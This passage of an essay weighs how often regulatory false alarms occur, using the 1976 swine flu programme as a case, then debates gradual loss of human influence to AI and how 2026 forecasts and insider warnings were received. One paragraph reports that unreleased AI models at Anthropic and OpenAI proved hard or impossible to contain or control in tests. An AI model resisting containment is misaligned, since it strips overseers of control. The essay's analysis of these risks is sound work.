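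Hansen and Tickner found the cases by searching for terms such as "health scares" and "over-regulation", and by interviewing experts from universities, industry, campaign groups and think tanks. Most of the cases came from four works. To count as a false alarm, a case had to meet two conditions. Regulators must have acted against the suspected risk, and later evidence must have given at least "high confidence", meaning 67% or more, that the risk did not exist. Their full list divides as follows:

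| Verdict | Cases | Example |
|---|---|---|
| The risk was real | 28 | Acid rain |
| The evidence is unsettled | 32 | Mobile phones and brain tumours |
| Regulators never acted | 11 | The MMR vaccine and autism |
| Critics considered only some of the risks | 7 | Nuclear power |
| Reducing one risk could increase another | 6 | Nitrites in cured meat |
| Genuine false alarm | 4 | Saccharin |

The other three false alarms concerned food irradiation, a maize disease and swine flu. Four is strikingly few, given that critics of regulation had every reason to choose their strongest examples.

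However, the number of false alarms is low partly because the definition is strict. The claim that the MMR vaccine caused autism doesn't count because no health agency restricted the vaccine, even though the scare led fewer British parents to vaccinate their children. If all the cases without regulation and all the unsettled ones were groundless, the number of false alarms would rise from four to 47.

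Cox (2007), in *Regulatory False Positives*, also disputes the cases that the reviewers classed as real. Responding to an earlier version of the review, he argued that it counted highly uncertain risks as real when nobody had demonstrated any harm. For example, he said it treated regulators' deliberately cautious assumptions as true values and ambiguous statistical associations as proven causes. Hansen and Tickner acknowledge that such judgements are partly subjective, and they published their list so that others could repeat the exercise.

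They also conclude that false alarms are rare compared with misses, but their evidence can't establish this. Most of the case studies in the agency's two volumes describe ignored warnings that turned out to be right. Nobody compiled a matching list of ignored warnings that turned out to be wrong. Boettiger and Hastings found the same problem with studying only populations that had collapsed. The review gives good reason to distrust critics' lists of false alarms, but it provides little evidence of how likely the next alarm is to be right.

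One of the four genuine false alarms shows how quickly people can agree. In January 1976, twelve soldiers at Fort Dix in New Jersey fell ill with flu, and one of them died. The virus was similar to the one that had killed at least 40 million people in 1918–19. By 24 March, the experts President Ford consulted had voted unanimously to vaccinate the whole country. About 40 million Americans were vaccinated, but the epidemic never came. The government suspended the programme after 107 reported cases of a rare neurological disease, including six deaths. The disease was more common among vaccinated people.

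The decision may still have been reasonable. The programme and the lawsuits that followed cost roughly $225 million, while the flu pandemic of 1968 had cost $3.9 billion. If vaccination would have prevented a similar epidemic, the programme was worth the money as long as the chance of one was above about 6%. But the experts barely considered one adviser's safer suggestion, which was to make the vaccine and store it until there were clearer signs of an epidemic. That would have avoided the side effects. The head of the government's disease agency and a few others thought the vaccine would then take too long to reach people.

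### Disagreements that more data might not end

Everyone in 1976 agreed that a flu epidemic would be bad. People don't agree that losing influence to AI would be.

Suppose an economy grows tenfold while people's share of its income falls from 60% to 12%. Their income doubles, so some people would say they have lost nothing important. People might still find paid work when AI is better at everything, provided there isn't enough AI to do it all. A surgeon who types faster than her secretary still gains by employing him, because her time is worth more in the operating theatre. Those who own shares in AI companies would gain without working.

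Kulveit and colleagues accept that people might stay rich in this way, but reply that wealth and rights depend on institutions, which people would no longer steer. A share certificate is valuable only if a court will enforce it, and governments have often seized property and revoked rights. Until now, even those governments have depended on people, which limited the harm they could do, but AI could remove that limit. Kulveit and colleagues also think it would be an enormous loss if people could no longer direct the economy towards ends they had chosen, even if living standards never fell.

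This reply shows that people's wealth would be less secure, but not that anyone would take it. Small shareholders have almost no say in the companies they own, yet they still get their dividends. But courts and legislatures protect those shareholders, and these institutions depend on people. Rising incomes would fit both views, and the seizures that would prove Kulveit and colleagues right might come only after the point of no return. The disagreement is also partly about values, because no data can establish whether influence matters apart from the benefits it brings.

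Other critics agree that losing influence would be bad, but doubt that people would passively let a catastrophe happen. In an August 2026 critique, Jedlička says he thinks a smooth transition is unlikely because disruptive technology has repeatedly provoked organized revolt. The Luddites, who were English textile workers, broke power looms in 1811 and 1812, and rioters attacked threshing machines in the 1830s. People have already resisted AI with hunger strikes, attempts to corrupt its training data, and union action in the creative industries.

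He thinks this resistance could turn into a conflict between people whose livelihoods depend on AI and people it has displaced if the harms go unaddressed. He also expects the United States, China and the European Union to follow different paths, which makes a single worldwide loss of influence less likely.

These are good reasons to doubt any smooth curve, but weaker reasons to expect a good outcome. Jedlička concedes that the machine-breakers' direct impact was often short-lived. He does not rule out catastrophe, and a violent struggle over AI could be a disaster in itself. A lack of protest would not settle the argument either, since people might be quiet because AI serves them well or because they no longer have any way to object.

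### Wouldn't people notice and stop it?

Kulveit and colleagues raise this objection themselves and answer that people might notice the problem and still fail to stop it, because pressure in one part of society weakens resistance in the others. If voters want to tax automated work to protect jobs, companies that profit from automation can spend some of those profits on lobbying and on changing public opinion. If they defeat the tax, they have more money to fight the next proposal. AI could also give governments more influence over what citizens believe and do, which would make it harder for citizens to organize.

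If every attempt at reform has a 50% chance of success, people who keep trying will almost certainly succeed eventually. But if each failure halves the next attempt's chance of success, there is a 29% chance that they never succeed. If the first attempt has only a 10% chance and each failure still halves the next, the chance of never succeeding is 81%. If failures do reduce later chances in this way, people who start while they still have plenty of influence are much better off than people who wait for conclusive evidence.

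Failures don't always weaken a movement. A defeated tax might anger voters enough to elect a government that passes a stronger one. Jedlička thinks these scenarios leave out this kind of response. Nobody has measured which effect would be larger.

Slow losses also compete for attention with sudden ones. *Policy Myopia as a Mechanism of Gradual Disempowerment in Post-AGI Governance* (Sahoo, 2026) argues that institutions neglect slow structural risks because visible crises keep using up their money and experts. The paper supports this with simulations, which depend on its assumptions, but there are real examples of the pattern. The US government responded to twelve sick soldiers within two months, but the rise in midlife deaths continued for about 16 years before anyone drew national attention to it.

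### How people received the warnings of 2026

Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, checked 18 months of forecasts and found that the public underestimated progress the most, along with superforecasters, who have the best records at predicting geopolitical events. AI experts did better but still expected slower progress than occurred. Company leaders were slightly too optimistic, and what they predicted within six months tended to take six to 18 months. People often dismiss predictions of rapid progress as hype from companies with something to sell. It was reasonable to distrust the leaders because of their motives, but people who ignored them altogether ended up further from the truth.

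The largest miss was in mathematics. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, the median estimate was that AI would not solve a famous open problem, such as a Millennium Prize problem, until about 2054. It took less than two years. Mills (2026), in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, reports that an Anthropic mathematician used an unreleased version of Claude to prove the Riemann hypothesis, one of the Millennium Prize problems. Todd, who was more bullish than most, had given this a 7% chance of happening by the end of 2027. His early errors arose partly because he couldn't tell whether a recent acceleration would last, so he often forecast something halfway between the old trend and the new one. That is a sensible way to handle uncertainty, but it produces forecasts that are too slow whenever the acceleration lasts.

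Some forecasts were roughly right or too fast. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* found that median forecasts for that year were mostly close. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, estimated that progress on measurable predictions was about 65% as fast as in their own scenario of very rapid change, and later raised the figure to 75%. Todd also notes that most forecasters correctly expected little effect on GDP and employment by now. Anyone who had warned of mass unemployment by 2026 would have raised a false alarm, and people may trust later warnings less because of it.

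People with better information don't necessarily agree either. Mills drew on more than two dozen sources familiar with the internal debates at Anthropic and OpenAI. They said that many employees no longer believe the most powerful internal models can be safely released, and that these models have been difficult or impossible to contain or control in tests. Insiders know far more about these models than the public does, yet some think the problem can be fixed, while others want the companies to stop training new models.

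The article's sources were anonymous, and worried employees may be more willing to talk to a reporter, so it can't show how common these views are. But Anthropic's alignment lead also wrote publicly in September that development was quickly becoming too fast to keep safe.

The companies have responded to some extent. OpenAI told Mills it had adopted safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic said it might hold back even if doing so harmed the company, and that it had delayed training a recent model to improve security. But employees told Mills they feared executives would choose profit over safety. A company that slows down alone suffers all the losses from doing so, and it may make the world little safer if its rivals carry on. 80,000 Hours' *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?* reports that more than 1,350 employees of leading AI companies have signed a statement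 calling for an international effort to develop ways to manage the speed of AI development.
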